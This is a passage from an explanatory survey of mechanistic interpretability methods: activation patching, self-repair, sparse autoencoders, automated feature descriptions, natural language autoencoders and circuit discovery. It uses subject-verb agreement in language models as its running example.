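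Removing the interaction from the score does not solve the problem. Some heads in the same circuit detect that a name appears twice, and they matter only when later heads are active. Their denoising effects are close to zero, so ranking heads by denoising leaves out nearly all of them.

### Where the network uses it

Once the subject has appeared, its number can be determined from every activation, so testing whether the number is present reveals little about where agreement happens. It is more useful to find where changing the number changes the verb. Researchers call this localisation, and they do it by repeating one intervention across layers, positions or components and comparing the effects.

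A network can use the subject's number at different positions in different layers. In sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy", Hao and Linzen could bring accuracy close to zero by altering the representation only at the subject's position, in any layer up to the sixth. In the last layer, the position of the hidden verb mattered instead. Lasri and colleagues placed the transfer of information from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8, with most of it passing through other words. The processing can be more concentrated in an LSTM. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found that two units largely handled number over long distances.

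The effect of altering a representation also depends on the sentence. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is a second clue that the subject is singular. Hao and Linzen found that altering BERT's representation at the subject's position had no effect in this sentence, even when they also altered the one at "admires", because BERT had encoded the subject's number across more of the sentence.

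Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the original prompt and the corrupted one. Pairing "The keys to the cabinet" with "The key to the cabinet" traces the subject's number. Pairing it with "The keys to the cabinets" traces the number of the nearest noun, and pairing it with "The doors to the cabinet" traces whether the subject is "keys" or "doors". A component that makes the model expect a verb may behave the same way on all four prompts, in which case none of these comparisons will find it.

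In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda compared two such choices, swapping a key word for a similar one and adding random noise to its vector. When they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak in the early-middle MLP layers, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping words.

Agreement is an unusually easy case because the prompts differ by a single word. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically for agreement, with a correlation of 0.996. For IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the names, but 0.509 when they replaced them with three different names. In GPT-2 Medium it fell to 0.15. A method that gives stable results for agreement may therefore not do so for other tasks.

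The choice of metric can affect which heads researchers detect. Using swapped names, Zhang and Nanda looked at two heads that push against the right name. Measuring the logit difference detected both, while measuring probability detected only one. Probability can miss such heads when the right answer is already unlikely. For example, a fall from 2% to 0.5% is only 1.5 percentage points, but it cuts the odds to about a quarter.

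The result of patching depends on the site, which can be one neuron, one head or a whole layer. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together gave a sharper peak than restoring them one at a time and adding up the effects. Denoising a late component also restores what earlier components contributed to it, so a large effect there does not mean that the computation happens there. The choice of directions also matters. Hao and Linzen found no effect in BERT's top layers with directions taken from the subject's position, but directions taken from the verb's position reduced accuracy to 7.6% in layer 12.

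Whether localisation also shows where to edit a model is a separate question.

### Self-repair

Ablating a component often changes the output less than its own contribution would suggest, because later components change too. *The Hydra Effect* reported this for whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

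*self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect*

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. Part of the repair comes from normalization rather than from other heads or MLPs. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of self-repair.

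Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that much apparent self-repair is the loss of an opposing effect that was already active before the ablation. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit for "are", and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 3. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 5. The formula gives a self-repair of 3, even though no other component has started to compensate.

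One study used four models that judged statements as true or false to test whether downstream directions act as backups or counterweights. It gradually moved the values of the neurons that carried the verdict towards their values for the opposite answer, rather than deleting those neurons. A backup that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then rise, while a counterweight should change in proportion to the shift. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three settings also predicted the settings in between fairly well. The study covers only one task and one answer position, with a smaller test on indirect object identification (IOI).

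The IOI circuit seems to contain both counterweights and dormant backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one so-called backup head lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed, as a counterweight might. Another has an effect of only 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the removal, which looks more like a dormant backup. Three others have almost the same effect with or without the name movers.

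### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

Hu and colleagues compare self-repair to the zebra finch experiments, where suddenly silencing a brain region and permanently damaging it gave different results. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* attributes the sudden loss of song to a disturbance in a downstream area. The bird's song recovered once that area had adjusted its own activity. A researcher who only silenced the region would have judged it essential to singing, and one who studied a lesion only after recovery would have judged it irrelevant.

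Ablating an attention head resembles suddenly silencing a brain region, because the remaining weights don't change. It tests whether the network currently depends on the head. Removing the head and then training the network further is closer to a lesion, after which the brain has time to adapt. This tests whether the network could learn to do without the head.

Brains also provide a parallel to the two-head example. According to *Methods matter*, an animal that permanently loses one of two areas involved in rapid eye movements has only temporary difficulty, but an animal that loses both has lasting problems.

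### Interventions outside the normal range

An intervention can put a network into a state that no prompt produces, and how the network behaves in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, patching single coordinates often enough is bound to produce such a state. Suppose normal activations have two coordinates and lie within a distance of 1 of zero. The points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both normal. Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from zero and therefore outside the normal range.

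Zero ablation can push a model towards a particular answer while seeming only to remove information. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 for plural subjects and 2 for singular ones, so the neutral value is 3. Zero is further from 4 than 2 is, so setting the neuron to zero pushes the model hard towards "is". Ahmad and colleagues argue that, for ablation in general, the data rather than the researcher determine how large the change is.

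Noise can have a similar effect. In Zhang and Nanda's noise experiments on IOI, one early head appeared to hurt performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps. The noise had largely removed the head's usual attention pattern. Hao and Linzen got their strongest results with *α* = 5, which moves each coordinate to the other side, four times as far out as it started. Smaller values gave the same pattern with weaker effects.

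One check is to measure how far a patched activation *a* lies from normal ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) records the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of a component's normal activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much the activations usually vary in each direction:

*d = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))*

By default, the library flags activations whose distance from the mean is above 2. A sensible threshold depends on the number of dimensions, though, since ordinary activations with 512 independent, normally distributed coordinates would typically lie about 23 from the mean. The library then labels a flagged activation harmful if it has a large effect on the output. This label is a useful warning, but a large effect could also be genuine.

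Distance cannot settle every case. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over patches that change the output through a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen when researchers patch a subspace, and Wu and colleagues questioned how common it is in practice. Random-direction controls, gradual changes in patch strength and replacement values from real prompts all help, but even a real value can be inconsistent with the other activations in the run. For example, a head's output from "The key" is normal by itself but may never occur alongside activations that mark the subject as plural.

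### From an effect to "the mechanism"

Suppose a researcher copies one head's output from "The key to the cabinet" into "The keys to the cabinet", sees "are" change to "is", and concludes that this head is the mechanism of agreement. The result shows that the head can change the verb on these prompts. Joshi and colleagues object that calling it *the* mechanism also implies that the head is necessary and that nothing else does the same job. They recommend testing both noising and denoising as a practical step towards supporting that claim.

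A further assumption is that the effect would stay the same if another part of the network changed. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan show that patching one site at a time generally cannot test this. Their remedy is to measure the effect of B twice, once with A normal and once with A changed. If *y* is the logit difference and a prime marks a changed component, the quantity of interest is

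*[y(A′, B) − y(A′, B′)] − [y(A, B) − y(A, B′)]*

If B's effect is the same whether A works or is removed, the difference between the two measurements is zero. In the two-head example, B's effect is 0 while A works and 6 once A is removed, so the difference is 6. In the IOI circuit, Kadu and colleagues changed a head that feeds a name mover while holding the name mover's output fixed. The name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They treat this result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

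An effect that carries over still has more than one possible explanation. The head might pass later components the information that "keys" is plural. Or it might supply something they need to use that information, whether the subject is singular or plural, as a lamp needs electricity whatever colour it shines. Neuroscientists call the first role instructive and the second permissive, and removing the component can disrupt the behaviour in either case.

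## What does a unit or direction stand for?

An intervention can show that a direction in the activations changes the verb without showing what the direction stands for. To answer this content question, a researcher has to choose a unit to describe, such as a neuron or a direction, and then work out what it means.

### Choosing the unit

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for a neuron or direction inside the model and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and call what it represents the content.

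A badly chosen unit or direction may have no content that anyone can state briefly. If one direction mixes "plural subject" with "inside a quotation", every short description of it will have exceptions. Hu and colleagues treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, and this is one way it can be wrong.

Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as carving a network "at its joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the single correct level, and the best units for controlling a model's output may not be the best for detecting deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a set of units by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding.

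### Number, meaning or spelling

Suppose a direction is active at "keys" and inactive at "key". It might stand for grammatical number, for the idea of more than one thing, or for a word ending in -s. These coincide for most English nouns, so its activity on thousands of ordinary sentences could fit all three interpretations, but we can tell the interpretations apart by testing less typical nouns.

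| Phrase | Grammatically plural | More than one thing | Ends in -s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The scissors (one pair) | Yes | No | Yes |
| The family | No | Yes | No |
| These sheep | Yes | Yes | No |
| The bus | No | No | Yes |

A direction for grammatical number should be active at "scissors" and "sheep" but not at "family" or "bus". One for plural meaning should be active at "sheep" and "family" but not at "scissors". One for the ending should be active at "scissors" and "bus" but not at "sheep". ("Family" is singular in American English, but British speakers often say "the family are".)

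In the test sentence "The sheep are", the activation at "sheep" can't depend on the verb, which comes later, so at that point the sheep might be one animal or several. The researcher has to read the direction at "are" or later, or put the clue to number before the noun, as in "these sheep". Varying the clue ("two sheep", "many sheep") also tests whether the direction responds only to "these".

This procedure can only choose between meanings that somebody has thought of. Joshi and colleagues compare it to first contact with speakers of an unknown language, where a word that seems to mean "cold" could refer to temperature or discomfort, or be a metaphor. More examples help only if they distinguish between those possibilities.

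### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is the most obvious unit, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron, for example, responds to both lipstick and wild boars.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It proposes that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and having only a few active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation *x* of *n* numbers as

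*x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ*

Each *f* is a feature's direction and each *a* is how active that feature is. There are many more features than numbers (*m* is much larger than *n*), but most of the *a*'s are zero.

For example, a layer with two numbers can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

*f₁ = (1, 0),  f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)*

If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring the negative values gives the right answer. If the first two features are active together, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identifies the right features but at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out to (0, 0), as if none were. The arrangement works only when features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, because the first neuron's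 activation changes with all three features.

Methods such as principal component analysis can't find more directions than there are dimensions, so they can't recover features in superposition. The superposition hypothesis also assumes that features are directions. Sharkey and colleagues report that the success of linear probes and steering suggests this is true for some concepts, but that some models don't represent every concept this way.

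### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from activations alone. The researcher runs the language model on a large amount of text, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a small network on them. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions:

*z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)*

*x̂ = W_d z + b_d*

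ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The columns of *W_d* are the learned directions. Training lowers the average of

*‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which favours explanations with few active features, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* most active features (TopK). Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on 500 million tokens, and the ones for Gemma-2-2b learned 73,728 features from activations of 2,304 numbers each.

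Neither term in the loss measures meaning or how the language model uses the activation. Researchers hope that the directions that reconstruct activations sparsely are the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features each.

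When every true feature was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Real features may be easier to find than random directions. But this test had a correct answer, so the SAEs' failure can't be explained by there being many equally good ways to divide an activation.

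SAEs of real models also leave things out. Sharkey and colleagues report that replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. What an SAE leaves out also depends on the text used to train it. SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one.

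### How a language model describes a feature

Nobody can label tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers give the job to a language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the original model on a large text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model the passages where it is most active, and ask what they have in common.
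3. Give the description to a language model and test whether it can predict the feature's activity.

There are several ways to do the last step. In simulation scoring, the model predicts how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In detection scoring, it picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. Given the description "plural nouns", it should accept a mark on "keys" and reject one on "the".

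The strongest examples can give a misleading picture of the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores when the test used only randomly chosen passages, although SAE features still beat the alternatives. The choice of text also matters. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study in which people gave the same directions in BERT dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. For example, a direction for plural nouns might look like "small metal objects" in a hardware catalogue. In a text without words like "sheep" or "scissors", the explanations "plural nouns" and "words ending in -s" could score almost the same.

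### High scores on random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether good scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. Then they sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama-3.1-70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

The random and trained models got similar scores in many settings, particularly the larger models. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores were close to chance. This suggests that the score depends heavily on the text. A random network still gives the word "keys" a consistent activation, so an SAE can find a feature for it, and a language model can describe that feature accurately.

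Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and here the trained and random models did differ. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Similarly, *SAEBench* (2025) found that SAEs of the trained Pythia-1b did much better than SAEs of a random version on most tests that used labelled concepts, but only slightly better on description scores.

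Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but randomized parts of the SAE. One baseline fixed its directions at random values, one fixed its encoder at random values, and one let each direction move only a little from its random start (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The baselines scored close to ordinary SAEs on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on finding labelled concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

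These baselines are less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, so training can change it substantially. Even so, a high description score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units.

Scoring a description by the feature's effects is a stricter test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) changed features' activity and scored how well their descriptions fitted the change in the model's output. Features from a random SAE had uninterpretable effects, even in late layers. The method is not very informative for early layers, where scores were low for all features.

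### Features that split, absorb one another or change

The sparsity penalty can produce misleading features. Suppose the activation at "keys" is *p + q*, where *p* and *q* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that represent plurals and keys respectively. An SAE could use one feature for each, with a total penalty of 2. Or it could learn a single "keys" feature along *p + q*, which reconstructs the activation just as well but has a lower loss, because its penalty is only √2, or about 1.41.

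In this example of feature absorption, the SAE's plural feature is active at "doors" and "cabinets" but not at "keys", because the feature for "keys" also encodes that the word is plural. A researcher who ablates the plural feature and sees no change in "The keys to the cabinet are" could wrongly conclude that grammatical number doesn't matter there.

In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones, such as a feature for plural tools and another for plural animals. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether this is a fault, since both levels of detail may be useful. In the extreme case, however, an SAE could have one feature for every example, which would explain nothing.

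SAEs that start from different random values (seeds) can also learn different features. The artificial data suggest that this happens partly because very different sets of directions can reconstruct activations about equally well. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still lists absorption, splitting and instability between seeds among the failure modes of SAEs. A feature that appears in only one of several SAEs is therefore a weak candidate for a unit of the model.

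### Putting activations into words

Other tools use a language model to describe an activation directly, without using a dictionary of features. Patchscopes takes an activation from the model under study (the target) and inserts it into a second model (the verbaliser) as that model completes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The verbaliser is often a copy of the target and needs no extra training. LatentQA instead fine-tunes the verbaliser on questions about activations whose answers are already known. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes Activation Oracles, which are lightly fine-tuned copies of the target that also answer questions in ordinary language.

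Training on known answers limits what a verbaliser can learn. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for them. Their natural language autoencoder has a verbaliser that turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Training lowers the average of

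*‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²*

The text therefore has the same role as the list of active features in an SAE. Training for both models starts with Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that allow a good reconstruction. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance. Their unit is the whole activation at one token and layer, so the method doesn't show which direction corresponds to which part of the description.

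### Whose knowledge is it?

Suppose a verbaliser reads the activation at "cabinet" in the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" and writes "plural subject, probably followed by 'are'". The activation determines the whole prompt, so the verbaliser might have recovered the prompt and worked out the grammar itself. Its answer would then be correct, but it wouldn't show what the activation represents for the target model.

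*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) found that earlier tests, which asked for facts such as a country's currency, could not rule this out. With Llama-3.1-8B, a LatentQA verbaliser averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%, but the same model also got 64% when it was given only the prompt and the question.

They then fine-tuned the target, but not the verbaliser, on biographies of invented people with invented tastes. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. In the reverse experiment, they trained only the verbaliser on information about the invented people, and the LatentQA verbaliser still gave the "right" answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

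Later experiments show that a verbaliser's descriptions can contain information that is not in the text the model read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) fine-tuned three versions of each of four base models, each version to conceal a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The verbaliser had been trained only on the original model, yet its descriptions named the secret word at 14–27% of positions. The three versions read identical text, so the differing answers could not have come from the text alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and recovered the secret word for most models.

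These results fit with those of Li and colleagues. A verbaliser may be able to identify a familiar idea that is active in the target, such as "moon", but fail to recover information that only the target contains, such as an invented person's favourite drink.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks candidate phrases by how well they match an activation and includes a similar control. It swaps in a different activation while keeping the candidates fixed, to test whether the ranking depends on the activation.

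### Checking the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and other words to match, reconstructed activations from the old and new descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the steering worked and the model no longer rhymed with "rabbit".

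That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, which is harder to explain as the edit making a particular word more likely. A similar edit could test agreement, by changing "plural subject" to "singular subject" and checking whether "are" becomes "is".

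Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's claims about the text were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true. They also found that deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable to use for checking individual claims.

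The post's own experiment is more worrying because it shows that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a true description, though it covered only one fairly small model. It compared two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained from normal summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. The second explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the first, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The false summaries still usually quoted the last word correctly, and an autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached 67%. A few accurate words may therefore be enough for a good reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* identifies the training objective as a cause of false descriptions with low error, because it compares each reconstruction with a single activation and never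 requires a description to rule out other accounts of that activation.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) includes tests with known answers. In one, Qwen3-8B had to judge an author's native language or age group, or the period of a book. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The activations evidently held information that the model could not report when asked directly.

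Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during a short final stage of training, which made the claims substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. With longer ordinary training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or a method for solving a mathematics problem.

### Correlation and misrepresentation

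A philosophical problem underlies these practical difficulties. Most evidence about what a unit represents is that it is active when something is true of the input, but every unit's activity correlates with many things at once. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a piece of texture, and correlation gives no reason to prefer one of these interpretations.

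Correlation also can't account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is, but its states carry as much information about the object as those of someone without the glasses.

The same thing happens with subject-verb agreement. Suppose a direction is active whenever the subject is plural, and sometimes also at "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets", after which the model wrongly writes "are". The direction correlates better with "the subject is plural, or a plural noun has misled the model" than with "the subject is plural". If a state's content is whatever it correlates with best, the direction was accurate even at "cabinets" and did not misrepresent the subject as plural, although that seems the natural way to describe the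 mistake.

### Fixing content by use or function

One way to decide what a direction stands for is to look at how the rest of the network uses it. Suppose later layers respond to the direction by choosing a plural verb, which is correct only when the subject is plural. By this test, the direction stands for a plural subject, and it misrepresents the subject when it is active after "The key to the cabinets", where the subject, "key", is singular.

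Williams and colleagues describe a debate, centered on this point, about whether models have beliefs. Early studies trained probes to predict whether a statement was true, and one paper's title claimed that a model "knows when it's lying". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it appropriately. Marks and Tegmark then showed that moving activations along a direction found by such a probe made models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Herrmann and Levinstein have since argued that a state can meet the requirements for belief to varying degrees.

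How a network uses a direction narrows down what the direction stands for, but doesn't always settle it. A researcher can distinguish "the subject is plural" from "write a plural verb" by testing other words that depend on number. A direction for a plural subject should also make "they" more likely than "it" later in the sentence, while an instruction about the next verb should not. "Family" is again useful because an American writer may give it a singular verb and a plural pronoun, as in "The family is late because they missed the train". A direction for plural meaning should affect the pronoun more than the verb.

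Another reply is that a direction represents whatever it has the function of tracking. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump. Similarly, a direction may track both plural subjects and plural attractors. If training preserved it because tracking subjects helped predict verbs, then it represents plural subjects, and its responses to attractors are errors. The "keys" feature of a random network has no function because training did not shape it, which also explains why it seems to represent nothing even though its description is accurate.

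Training may not have favoured one meaning of a direction over another. In most English sentences the subject is also the first noun, so a direction that tracks either one would have helped the model about equally. To decide between them, we would need evidence about how the direction developed, or evidence from sentences where the subject is not the first noun.

A third group of theories concerns whole sets of states and whether the relations among them mirror relations in the world. If the activations for the twelve months lay in a circle in calendar order, that arrangement would be evidence about what all twelve stand for, which no single direction could provide. SAEs are poorly suited to finding such evidence because they split an activation into separate features and leave the arrangement unexplained.

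## How do the parts produce the behaviour?

A researcher can know that a direction stands for "plural subject", and that the verb depends on it, without knowing the steps that lead from "keys" to "are". Answering the mechanism question means finding those steps. Mueller and colleagues take their definition of a mechanism from the study of causality, where it means a chain of causes and effects from a first event to a last one.

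An answer has to describe what each part does and how the parts' operations depend on one another. For subject-verb agreement, Yao and colleagues list three things any mechanism must do: identify and store the subject's number, carry it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favour the matching verb form.

### From a cause to a role

Suppose that ablating an attention head makes "are" less likely after "The keys to the cabinet". The head might mark "keys" as the subject so that later layers use the right noun, copy the grammatical number of "keys" to the last position, or cancel a singular signal from "cabinet". All three explanations fit the ablation result, but they predict different results when the researcher replaces the head's output with its output from another prompt.

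| What the head does | Ablation | Output copied from "The key to the cabinet" | Output copied from "The keys to the cabinets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks "keys" as the subject | Towards "is" | No change | No change |
| Copies the subject's number | Towards "is" | Towards "is" | No change |
| Cancels the number of "cabinet" | Towards "is" | No change | Towards "is" |

The layer 13 head that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b behaves like a copier, since swapping its output between "key" and "keys" prompts moves the model's verb preference most of the way to what it is on the other prompt.

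An attention head can carry the subject's grammatical number without being the part that finds the subject. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) reports a head in Gemma 2B that writes the subject's number along a single direction, which later neurons read. This head attends broadly to the sentence, while a head four layers later focuses on the subject noun. Words after the subject had already received information from the subject in the middle layers, so the first head could have picked up the number from those words.

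Attention patterns have the opposite limitation, because they show which words a head attends to but not what information it moves. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) sorts twelve heads by their patterns. Some attend strongly from the verb's position to the subject, some spread their attention over all earlier words, and some attend mainly to their own position. The paper does not treat this sorting as conclusive, and a head that attends to "keys" could be moving the word's number, its meaning or something else.

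A head that affects the verb's score may not encode a difference between verb forms. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) includes languages and verbs whose form stays the same when the subject changes, like "had" in "the key had" and "the keys had". Changing the subject can still change that form's score. The paper therefore describes the heads it found as supporting the right form in context, but not always as encoding a difference in inflection.

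### How the parts depend on one another

Once researchers know what several parts do, they still have to work out how the parts are connected. The mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues describe shows how interventions can help. The activity that predicted the mouse's movement could have depended on a loop of neurons within one side of the brain, both sides could have maintained it redundantly, or each side could have needed the other to maintain it.

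The pattern quickly returned after scientists briefly silenced one side, but not after they silenced both. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two sides are partly redundant and that one can restore the other. If each side had relied only on its own loop, nothing would have restored the pattern in a silenced side. If each had needed the other, silencing one should have disrupted both.

Two attention heads can't depend on each other in this way within a single pass through a transformer, because information only flows from earlier layers to later ones. But a later head may depend on an earlier one, or carry the same information by a separate route. To trace such routes, Yao and colleagues changed a neuron at the subject's position and measured how far the verb preference moved. They then repeated the change while holding a head's input from that position at its original value:

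*effect through the head = effect of the neuron − effect with the head's input held fixed*

If the neuron moves the preference by 10% normally and by 2% with the head's input held fixed, 8 percentage points of its effect pass through the head. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, most of the top-ranked neurons before and after the layer 13 head worked mainly through it.

### Circuit discovery

Circuit discovery combines these tests to search a whole network. Yao and colleagues' study of agreement went roughly as follows:

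1. *Choose the behaviour and the prompts.* They used 400 pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" to find the circuit, and a separate 192 to test it.
2. *Score the components.* They tested each attention head by intervention. Pythia-1b has far more neurons than heads, so they estimated each neuron's importance from its activation *v* and the verb preference *m*:

   *score = average of v × ∂m/∂v*

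The second factor is the gradient, which measures how quickly the preference would change if the activation changed slightly. Because the score is only an estimate, the researchers ablated and swapped the top-ranked neurons to check their effects. They then traced the routes between neurons and heads. Finally, they dropped neurons whose removal made almost no difference, which cut the candidates from 21 to 18.

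The finished circuit has ten neurons at the subject's position, in layers 1 to 12 (counting from 0). They respond strongly to plural nouns, but respond to singular nouns about as much as to words that aren't nouns. The head in layer 13 carries the signal to the last word, where the circuit has eight neurons in layers 14 and 15. Some promote the correct verb form, and others oppose it.

To measure necessity, Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's activations with their averages. The average preference for the correct verb, on the same logarithmic scale as before, fell from 3.48 to 0.76:

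*necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%*

For sufficiency, they swapped in the circuit's activations from the other sentence of each pair. The preference went to −2.29, while changing the subject noun itself takes it to −3.48:

*sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%*

Intervening on the head and every neuron at the same positions and layers raised the figures only slightly, to 83% and 88%, although that set has about 6,000 times as many neurons.

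Tests of the circuit also give some evidence that the head carries the number of the subject rather than of the first noun. Yao and colleagues tried altered prompts such as "At the office, the guard near the doctors", and the only alteration they name as a failure is the added adverb, so swapping the head's output presumably still worked on these prompts. If the head carried the number of the first noun, the swap would have had no effect, because "office" is singular in both sentences of each pair.

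Yao and colleagues don't consider the circuit complete. A second head, in layer 15, and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal. They left out the first MLP layer because ablating it damages the model in general, though the model may construct the number signal there. They also chose a few of the candidate neurons by hand, so another team following the same steps might find a somewhat different circuit.

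### Attribution graphs

Neurons are often polysemantic, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build circuits from learned features instead, and draw a separate graph for each prompt. They do this with a replacement model, a copy of the network in which more interpretable parts stand in for the MLPs:

1. *Train a cross-layer transcoder.* This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the outputs of the MLPs instead of rewriting an activation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one.
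2. *Build the replacement model* by substituting the transcoder's predictions for the real MLP outputs.
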